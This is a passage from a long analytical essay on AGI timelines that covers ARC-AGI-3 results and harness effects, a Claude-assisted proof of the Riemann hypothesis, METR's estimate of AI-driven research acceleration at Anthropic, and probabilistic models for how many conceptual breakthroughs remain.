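According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system's score on each level is the number of actions a good first-time human player needed, divided by the number the system needed, then squared. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Taking fewer actions than the person earns no extra credit. This scoring penalises systems that try everything until something works.

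| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best models in ARC Prize's paper | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize first reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the figure in April. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the scores for Opus 5, which only matched earlier models on ARC-AGI-2. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called OpenAI's score of 7.8% scandalously bad, because ordinary people can solve the games, and scandalously good, because the company's previous model had scored 0.43% three months before. He noted that if the trend continued, systems would solve the whole test by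 the end of the year.

Astra also scored much higher, at 99.9%, with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9% score, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

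The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including one of its own, that compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, but 38.3% when OpenAI preserved and condensed its reasoning. The like-for-like gain is therefore from 7.8% to 62.7%. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) was still giving the same two figures for Astra.

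The higher score is legitimate, though. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so it is reasonable to let a model do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July Chollet had already ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. The distinction matters because a harness can contain its author's ideas about how to solve the task. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

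With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This refuted ARC Prize's expectation that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also wrote compact notes on the rules of each game, which ARC Prize describes as symbolic world models. This is some evidence against LeCun's claim that language models can't reliably predict the consequences of actions, although the games are far simpler than a kitchen or a road.

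ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the Standard harness, where Astra is still well short of 100%.

It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond these games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It did well on a game with common mechanics but worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, which is the weakness Marcus describes. One private test of one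 model isn't conclusive, and Astra's gain was larger.

### Deciding afterwards what was a breakthrough

Both sides can claim these results, because they disagree about what counts as a new idea. Nearly all the best systems of 2026 reason at length before they act. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Supporters of current methods can say that such a system is still a large neural network trained with a decades-old technique. Doubters can reply that larger models alone had failed on Chollet's first test for years, until developers introduced this idea. When OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did well on that test in December 2024, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough.

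We can't use the definition of a conceptual breakthrough to decide between them, because nobody has spent the money to find out how far the old kind of training would go without the idea. And nobody can know whether the idea is necessary for the milestone until someone reaches it.

The boundary between new ideas and existing methods also shifts as people get used to an idea. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step began as a prompting trick, and developers later built it into the models. By January 2026 Hassabis was counting "thinking" among the existing techniques that still had room to improve, and he said that scaling up "also involves innovation". If someone adds a good form of long-term memory in 2027 and AGI follows, Brockman could say that current methods were enough, and most of the 76% in the AAAI survey could say that scaling alone was not.

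When forecasting machine intelligence, whether an advance counts as a new idea matters less than how long it takes to arrive. If ideas as useful as reinforcement learning for reasoning arrive every two or three years, machine intelligence could come soon even if McCarthy is right that it needs new ideas. If the next idea is more like controlled fusion, it could take a very long time even though researchers know roughly what they are looking for.

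### Which observations would count

The score on the day a new kind of test appears is more informative than a later record, which is weak evidence by itself because developers can train for the format. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both began close to zero, as doubters would predict, and rose once developers had seen the tests. If systems scored 60% on the first day of the next version, that would be good evidence that current methods produce the general ability Chollet wanted to measure. A low score would be weaker evidence against this, because test designers tend to choose tasks that existing systems fail. Another silly mistake by a chatbot would also be weak evidence, since people with general intelligence make mistakes too.

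Marcus's view would gain support if scores on private tests like Witness stayed flat through several generations of models while public scores kept rising. LeCun's would gain even more if AMI Labs built a system that learned a practical skill from far less data than a language model needs, since that would show an important idea had been missing. The best evidence that current methods can handle learning after deployment would be a system that worked in an office for six months and improved as much as a new employee, using only saved notes, longer memory and routine retraining. If companies tried this for years and the systems still needed the same corrections every week, it would be reasonable to conclude that larger models would not fix the problem.

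Hassabis has proposed a more demanding test, described in The Free Press Journal, in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 tries to derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In the version given in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the system has knowledge up to 1901 and tries to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. If a model of the present kind passed either version, it would be hard to argue that current methods can't produce new ideas. A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so the system might fail because it had too little training text rather than because it couldn't reason as Einstein did.

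## What if AI systems can find the new ideas themselves?

Estimates of how long it will take to find the missing ideas usually start from how fast people found ideas in the past. If AI systems begin to find ideas too, or help people find them faster, the past rate will no longer predict the future one.

In the constant-rate model, a field that finds one idea every ten years on average has an 8% chance of finding three within a decade. Suppose each new idea also makes AI systems better at research, so that the rate of discovery doubles. The first idea still takes ten years on average, but the second takes five, the third two and a half, and so on.

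| Missing ideas | Constant rate: within 10 years | Doubling rate: within 10 years | Constant rate: within 74 years | Doubling rate: within 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 28% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 10 | About 0% | 17% | 21% | Over 99% |

With the doubling, three ideas take 17.5 years on average and ten take 20, so the number of missing ideas hardly affects the forecast. It depends mostly on how long the first idea takes, because that wait is at least half of the total.

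But the doubling is an assumption. If each idea is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the two effects cancel out and the odds are the same as for a constant rate. So the forecaster has to judge whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. The best evidence on this so far comes from mathematics and one AI company's internal work, and nearly all of it dates from the autumn of 2026.

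### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems

Mathematics is a good test because several forecasters had predicted, before the results of autumn 2026, when AI would solve famous open problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize problems, and offered $1 million for each. By the autumn of 2026 it had recognised a solution to only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

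In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the researchers' median forecast for AI solving a long-open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered an easier milestone, in which AI either solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists with one. The panel gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies a 50% chance by around 2037 if the chance rises steadily in between. Benjamin Todd gave AI a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027.

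The survey's date was already odd when the researchers gave it, because they expected machines to do every task better than human workers by 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve one of these problems. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them had solved. But it seems more likely that the researchers answered each question separately, as they did with tasks and occupations.

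AI companies announced several results on famous problems within a few months. In August 2026 Anthropic said that an unreleased version of its model Claude had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes it as a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, released their own papers proving that some fluid equations can fail when such a force acts. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased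 model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If we count that as AI solving the problem, it happened about 27 years before the researchers' median forecast. Todd's 7% is harder to fault because, like Fermi's 10% for a chain reaction, it allowed for the possibility. Still, nearly all these forecasters underestimated AI's progress, as they had with test scores.

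### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the points where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all of these points lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the number of primes up to any limit stays close to what a standard formula predicts. Freedom Bunker gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, for which the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262. A proof would guarantee that the error stays within known bounds even for numbers too large for anyone to check by counting.

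Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. He had also generated a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to release it. He says the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a much wider family of functions and supports a large part of number theory.

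Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. People have to check that, and also that the proof has no unfinished steps or added assumptions. Hindustan Times expected this to take weeks, but it took a day. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a library of mathematics written in it, certified that the statement and proof were correct.

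Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the two groups checked all 17 million lines of the proof. They ran several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The groups also worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

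The proof could now be wrong only if several independent programs shared a flaw or everyone who read the opening statement misread it. Both seem very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement, but that is only weak evidence against the proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

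Mathematicians can trust the proof without yet understanding it. Alpöge says he doesn't understand all of it himself and intends to write it up properly. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that by late November Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which gives some hope that a version people can read will follow.

### How much of the proof was Claude's?

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument depends on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge's note replaces that technique with a long chain of "theta lifts", an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

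Press accounts of the note disagree about who came up with the chain. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with finding it and Claude with working out its required length. Freedom Bunker says Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the decisive step, which he expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one suggestion from Claude, that the chain's length should be the square root of a quantity in the argument.

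All three rely on Alpöge's own account, which he qualifies heavily. He is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he based his description of them on a machine-written summary that he says "might make zero sense". He also works for Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before the announcement. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation of it was false. Motives don't affect the Lean checks, but they are a reason for some caution about his account of who did what.

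Even by the most modest account, Claude did a substantial part of the work. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to the timeline in his note, which he says Claude compiled, the work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. But Alpöge chose the problem, knew which old proof to imitate and directed the search, and nobody has reported how far Claude would have got without him.

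Even if AI systems can only recombine known ideas, that may not limit them much if recombination is enough to settle a problem that had been open for 167 years. A doubter can call the proof a recombination because the ingredients named in these accounts all existed already. Someone could say the same of AlphaGo, and of Szilard's chain reaction, which combined the neutron with an idea from chemistry.

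The proof is further evidence that the 117-year half-life of mathematical conjectures is now too long. What it implies about the ideas missing from AI is less clear. With the Riemann hypothesis, researchers knew exactly what they had to prove and could use a computer to check whether they had proved it. Nobody has written an equally precise, checkable statement for continual learning or good judgement.

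### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Some staff from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models for the work.

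In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

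That interval covers only statistical noise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

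There are other reasons to be careful with a single company's index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined an earlier jump, which Anthropic made with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for that model, in which case progress could slow again later, and that the company might optimise more for its own tests than for independent ones. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration it measured, which addresses the concern about computing power better than the one about tests.

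METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps them with their work and does not yet carry out research by itself. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are bad at estimating their own productivity, so the rise between the two polls may be more informative than either number.

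METR also looked for anything that would stop progress within the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*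 (2026) reproduces, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

That is a believable reason, but it means the best evidence for the estimate is secret. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the report somewhat more credible. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who follows this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

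### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI doubles a company's overall progress, it must more than double the researchers' speed, because progress also depends on things other than their work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Cotra first separates better algorithms from bigger training runs. A model's capabilities depend on both, and training runs are growing no faster than before. If training runs used to contribute as much as algorithms did, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If training runs contributed half as much, algorithms have to improve two and a half times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

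Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If only the researchers' work increases, making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. This raises her estimate of the increase needed to roughly ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

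She defines a tenfold speed-up as researchers getting as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. This is a higher bar than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate work and wait for one another. Greenblatt used a similar definition in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought a fourfold speed-up in this sense was very unlikely, but wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if it turned out to be true.

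Cotra's figure would be quite different with other assumptions, and she calls it very uncertain, so the agreement between ten and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Karthik Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), drops the assumption that only the researchers' work increased. A company whose researchers come up with ideas faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. In the model he borrows from Greenblatt, the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55, multiplied by experimental computing power raised to the power of 0.45. Tripling the pace through labour alone takes more than seven times as much labour, but tripling both labour and computing power is enough.

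On Tadepalli's account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. METR's finding doesn't refute him, because METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training, which is budgeted separately from computing power for experiments. But he infers the extra spending from the company's incentives, and outsiders can't see the data that would settle the matter. The answer affects forecasts because a speed-up that depends on more and more chips can continue only as long as the company can get them.

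The amount of code that researchers write is an even less reliable measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a researcher who spends half her time coding and half on other work, when neither can replace the other. Even instant coding would only double her output, and she would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers are using code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code isn't worth much.

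### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a model that includes this feedback and forecasts two milestones. An automated coder is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is harder to reach because research also involves deciding what to build and which experiments to run.

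The model estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) the company needs for an automated coder. It originally did this by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the length of task such a coder would have to complete. As AI takes over more of the research, effective compute grows faster and the later milestones come sooner.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
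|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

(Some press reports in October gave the group's date as 2034, but they were repeating a figure from January.)

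In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the change in April partly to new data. Kokotajlo had reduced his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threshold is a judgement, not something that can be measured, and at four months per doubling, lowering it brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

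The group recognised this weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), its forecasters wrote that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It tracks the speed-up minus one, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes this quantity doubles at regular intervals. A threefold speed-up would become fivefold after one doubling and ninefold after two. The new method changed their forecast dates only slightly.

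METR's report had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had earlier found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. Both findings can be true, because the grading averages many quantities, while the five-month lead is based only on the speed-up from AI.

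They published the November update quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their new date also depends heavily on one report about one company. If the true speed-up is closer to the 1.4 that METR found with all developers included, AI's contribution would be ahead of the scenario by much less, if at all. Tadepalli's correction would reduce it further.

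Mowshowitz takes the same evidence seriously but gives a lower probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra points out that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. These timelines are very short compared with those in the surveys, and the shortest depends heavily on the assumption that the acceleration keeps compounding.

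### Research that a computer can't check

METR's estimate and the Riemann proof both concern work with clear criteria for success. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof that no one has read. AI companies can often tell within days whether a change to a training method improves a test score, so an AI system can try many changes and keep those that work. METR gives the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

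A faster rise in the index also isn't direct evidence that anyone is finding conceptual breakthroughs sooner. A thousand small improvements to existing methods could double the rate of progress without bringing continual learning any closer. This matters only if current methods aren't enough for machine intelligence, in which case AI could make them much more efficient without finding the missing idea.

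Finding such an idea probably takes what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing before there are any results. AI systems did poorly when METR asked them to design new tests, and Naam similarly argues that AI lags on messy research work. According to McCandlish, who has seen the redacted evidence, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

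AI could still speed up the search for new ideas considerably despite a bottleneck of this kind. Suppose people would take ten years to find a missing idea, and half of that time goes into judgements AI can't help with. If AI made everything else instantaneous, finding the idea would take five years. If such judgements took up only a fifth of the time, it would take two. The saving would be smaller for an idea that researchers can test only slowly, for instance by watching whether a system gets better at an office job over six months, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the six months.

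## How should uncertainty about missing ideas shape a timeline?

Nobody knows how many ideas machine intelligence still needs, or how much AI will speed up the search for them. Some people conclude from this ignorance that machine intelligence must be far off, since nobody knows how to build it, while others conclude that it must be near, since the last missing idea could turn up any day.

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, comes close to the first mistake. The post sees "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years, and one of the grounds it mentions is that around three quarters of AI experts don't think larger language models will lead to AGI. Suppose the experts are right and something is missing. If it is one idea, and the field finds one every ten years on average, there is a 50% chance of finding it within seven years. If three ideas are missing, the chance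 is 3%. Bouchard's conclusion therefore requires several missing ideas or a slow rate of discovery, and a survey about scaling establishes neither. (Bouchard has other reasons too, and calls the post rough.)

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, describes something like the second mistake in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks people forecast what AI "could" do when they should forecast what it will do. Ord can't rule out that AI will transform the world within nine months, but he doesn't expect it. An event that could happen any day can still be very unlikely in a given year. For example, if three ideas are missing and the field finds one every ten years on average, the chance of finding all three in the next year is about 1 in 6,500.

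Being unsure how many ideas are missing makes both an early and a late arrival more likely. If two forecasters assume the same rate of discovery, one who is sure that three ideas are missing gives machine intelligence an 8% chance of arriving within ten years and a 98% chance of arriving by the end of 2100. One who thinks that one, three and ten missing ideas are equally likely gives it 24% and 73%. Their median estimates are close, at 27 and 29 years away.

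The median would move if the second forecaster considered three, ten and thirty missing ideas instead. But she would need a reason to think the number was large, and that reason would be what moved the date.

### A forecast with two cases

A forecaster who isn't sure that any ideas are missing can work out the odds for two cases and combine them.

In case A, current methods suffice and only engineering remains. Suppose machine intelligence then has an arrival rate of 0.2 a year, or an average wait of five years. The chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 10), or 86%, and arrival by 2100 is almost certain. In case B, one, three or ten ideas are missing and the field finds one every ten years on average, which gives the chances above of 24% within ten years and 73% by 2100.

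To combine the two cases, the forecaster multiplies the chance in each case by the probability that the case is true, and adds the results. With even weights, the chance within ten years is half of 86% plus half of 24%, which is 55%. By the end of 2100 it is 86%. If case A has a 20% weight instead, the chance is 36% within ten years and 78% by the end of 2100.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Equal weights roughly match the Cybernews poll on whether AGI requires a fundamental discovery, while a weight of 20% is closer to the usual reading of the AAAI survey on scaling.

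Lowering the weight on case A from 50% to 20% reduces the chance of machine intelligence within the decade by 19 percentage points, but the chance within the century by only 8. So two people who disagree about whether current methods suffice can give very different odds for 2036 and still both accept McCarthy's bet.

This depends on how fast ideas arrive in case B. If the field finds only one every fifty years, the same change of weight lowers the chance for the decade from 46% to 22% and the chance for the century from 66% to 46%. The more sceptical forecaster should then refuse the bet. If instead each new idea doubles the rate of discovery, case B alone gives 36% within ten years and over 99% by 2100, so the weight hardly affects the chance for the century.

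### After ten years without success

Suppose it is the end of 2036 and machine intelligence hasn't arrived. Someone who believed in case A would have given that outcome a 14% chance, while someone who believed in case B would have given it 76%. A forecaster who began with even weights multiplies each by a half, which gives 7% and 38%. Case A's share of the total is 7 out of 45, or about 15%. She can then recalculate her odds:

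| Date of forecast | Weight on case A | Within the next ten years | By the end of 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 50% | 55% | 86% | 2035 |
| End of 2026 | 20% | 36% | 78% | 2045 |
| End of 2036, having started at 50% | 15% | 31% | 70% | 2062 |
| End of 2036, having started at 20% | 4% | 24% | 66% | 2070 |

After ten years without success, the first forecaster's median moves back by 27 years. She would only be following the rule she adopted in 2026, though this might look like the old habit of postponing a failed prediction. The two forecasters' disagreement about the next ten years also shrinks from 19 points to 7, because the lack of success has led both to think that something is probably missing.

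Ord expects to revise his view in much the same way. He told Wiblin that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs. In the two-case forecast, a 50% probability on case A falls to 30% if machine intelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2031.

In practice, forecasters learn from much more than whether the machine has arrived. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. The author saw a reasonable case for raising the probability for 2033, since METR's trend had become more trustworthy, but thought the disappointing news outweighed it. The same evidence can therefore count against arrival in the next two years and, to some extent, in favour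 of arrival in the five after that.

New evidence doesn't always make a forecaster more certain. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, reduce its uncertainty. But if machine intelligence began to look further away, the group might become less certain, because it would spread its probability over more years.

### An early peak and a long tail

If the two cases are weighted equally, the chance of machine intelligence in the next year is about 11%. If ten years pass without it, the chance for the following year is about 5%, and after twenty years it is about 3%. The overall yearly chance falls because each year without success makes it less likely that the forecaster is in case A, where success comes quickly. Within each case, the yearly chance does not fall much over time.

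Dwarkesh Patel has a different reason to expect such a fall. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that AGI would come "this decade or bust", though by "bust" he meant only a lower probability per year. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train the largest systems more than fourfold each year. He argued that they couldn't keep doing so beyond 2030, because they would run short of chips, electricity and eventually money. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements.

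Both mechanisms help explain why some experts expect AGI either soon or not for a long time. They think current methods and the current growth in computing power have a good chance of producing AGI. If those fail, they see no particular reason for AGI to arrive in 2038 rather than 2058.

Forecasts of other uncertain milestones can have the same shape. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that someone would create a computer system capable of subjective experience, a different milestone from AGI, by various dates. The median answers were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The probability therefore rises by an average of two percentage points a year in the 2030s, but only 0.3 points a year between 2050 and 2100. The sample probably included too many people who think such systems are likely, so the level of the curve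 is less trustworthy than its shape.

The median alone gives little information about a forecast like this. With even weights, the two-case forecast gives a 10% chance of machine intelligence by the end of 2027, 25% by the autumn of 2029, 50% by early 2035, 75% by 2056 and 90% by 2116. The 2035 median doesn't show that a quarter of the probability falls within three years and another quarter after 2056.

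In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was then 2028, and his median was 2030. But he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by 2028, and his 80% interval (which leaves out the earliest and latest 10%) ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks almost anyone told only the median, "four years", would take it to mean three to five. He suggests that a policymaker who understood the whole forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away.

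### Broad or narrow timelines?

Ord concludes that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. One of his arguments is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster who names a narrow range has to believe that equally capable people, some with expertise she lacks, are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. He also points out that most of these people have broad timelines. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

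The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks. Many of the people who disagree spent only a few minutes on a survey question, and many have also underestimated the next year's test scores. Someone who has studied the question for years and forecast those scores well can reasonably give these people's views less weight. But that doesn't answer Ord's other point, since people who have studied the question for years tend to have broad timelines too.

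The best reply is that strong recent evidence can justify a narrower range. AI's progress since 2024 is evidence for case A. The question is how much certainty about case A a narrow timeline requires:

| Weight on case A | Within ten years | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 2116 |
| 80% | 74% | 2056 |
| 95% | 83% | 2040 |

Even for a forecaster who is 80% sure that current methods suffice, the chance that machine intelligence has arrived doesn't reach 90% until 2056. Good evidence for case A quickly raises the odds of an early arrival, but only near certainty in case A would eliminate the long tail of late dates. None of the evidence from 2026 seems strong enough to justify near certainty, because AI improved most on tests whose answers a computer could check.

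A forecaster can also defend a narrow range by arguing that any missing ideas would be found quickly. One *AI 2027* author argued this in reply to Patel's post for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and the author gave even odds by the end of 2028. The author expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and speed up the search for better algorithms. An idea that seemed due in 2032 would then arrive in the same year that AI reached that level. If this is right, late dates become less likely, and nobody has to show that current methods suffice.

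In a reply to the same post, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the missing ability might not require a new idea. AI systems are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, and they need more examples to learn from. He considered both differences of degree, and both were shrinking. So Patel's main example of a missing idea may belong in case A, which shows how hard it is to choose the weights.

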